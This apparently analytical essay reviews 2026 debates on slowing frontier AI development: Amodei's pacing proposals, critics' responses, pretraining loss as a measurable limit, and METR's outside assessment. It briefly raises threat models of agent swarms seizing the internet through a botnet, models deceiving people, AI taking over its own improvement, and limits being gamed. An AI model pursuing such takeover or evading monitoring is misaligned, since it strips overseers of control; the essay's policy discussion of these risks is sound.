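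In September, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

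He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.
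3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Companies can't slow down together partly because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, but legislators could change that law.

In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do.

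| | January | September and November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping AI | Untenable | Still "infeasible and undesirable" |
| Substantially slowing it | Untenable, apart from a "slight moderation" | Necessary; even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk |
| Who slows down | Autocracies, through chip controls, so that democracies can take more care | Companies in democracies as well |
| China | Would keep going; no way to enforce an agreement | Worth approaching, while keeping chip controls |

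So Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI down but not about stopping it, although in January he had treated the two as a single question. He may not consider a year or two "substantial", but he went from describing a modest slowdown as the most that geopolitics allowed to saying that companies must adopt a slower pace.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now says that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He did not refute his January argument that authoritarian countries would simply continue developing AI, and he had already suggested then that democracies could use such a lead to be careful. The biggest change was in how much of the lead he wanted to use, and how soon.

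He also defended his earlier opposition to a pause, arguing that researchers in 2023 would have had little to do with the extra time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason not to have paused research on those models, but a weaker reason to have gone without the extra time, since legislators could have used it to write laws and software maintainers could have used it to fix old code.

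Critics question Anthropic's position as both a competitor in the race and an advocate of rules for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race as it prepared to sell shares. He thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's legislative programme but objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others to race. Both criticisms are fair, but neither is a reason to reject the rules Amodei proposes, which would also bind Anthropic.

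### Measuring the pace

An agreement to slow down needs something that outsiders can measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed using pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%.

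Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone might be a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

Institutions also have little time to act, because models are improving faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Reducing the loss from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI about 11 months at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. A six-month adaptation buffer could now cover several such steps.

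Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on loss alone would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Finally, developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

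Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 840, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their average losses are 0.84 and 0.70, so only the second would seem to have reached a limit set between those figures. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a loss limit weaker than other proposals and possible to game, but still worth having alongside them.

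Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests other things to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Only the company has the information needed to track these. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the outside group METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

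It is reasonable to keep this evidence from competitors, but the public then has to trust METR's reading of it without seeing it. Bank supervisors work under similar secrecy but, unlike METR, can give orders to a bank. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures that help them judge each other's progress.

### When the two claims fit together

A person who calls releases unstoppable can consistently ask institutions to act if four conditions hold:

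- They mean that some release will happen, and leave open how many, how soon and how dangerous.
- The measures they want still do some good when a few actors refuse to cooperate.
- The measures can be ready in time, or the person also supports enough restraint to make them ready.
- People can survive and recover from the harm that remains.

Someone who calls releases unstoppable and still asks institutions to act is inconsistent if they reject restraint because a single defector would defeat it, then propose something that a single defector would also defeat. They are also inconsistent if they call institutions hopeless when discussing a law against release but rely on the same institutions elsewhere in their argument. If they oppose every delay while asking for a system that will take years to build, they may not be contradicting themselves, but they are asking for a remedy they expect to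 come too late.

Amodei meets the third condition better in September than he did in January, because he asks for the time his other proposals need. Ball meets the first condition when he leaves the number of agents open, but not when he dismisses all regulation. His identification system partly meets the second. He could meet the third without giving up his forecast by supporting rules that make companies contain their own agents and that delay the release of the most capable open-weight models until at least cloud providers and banks can tell whose agent they are dealing with.
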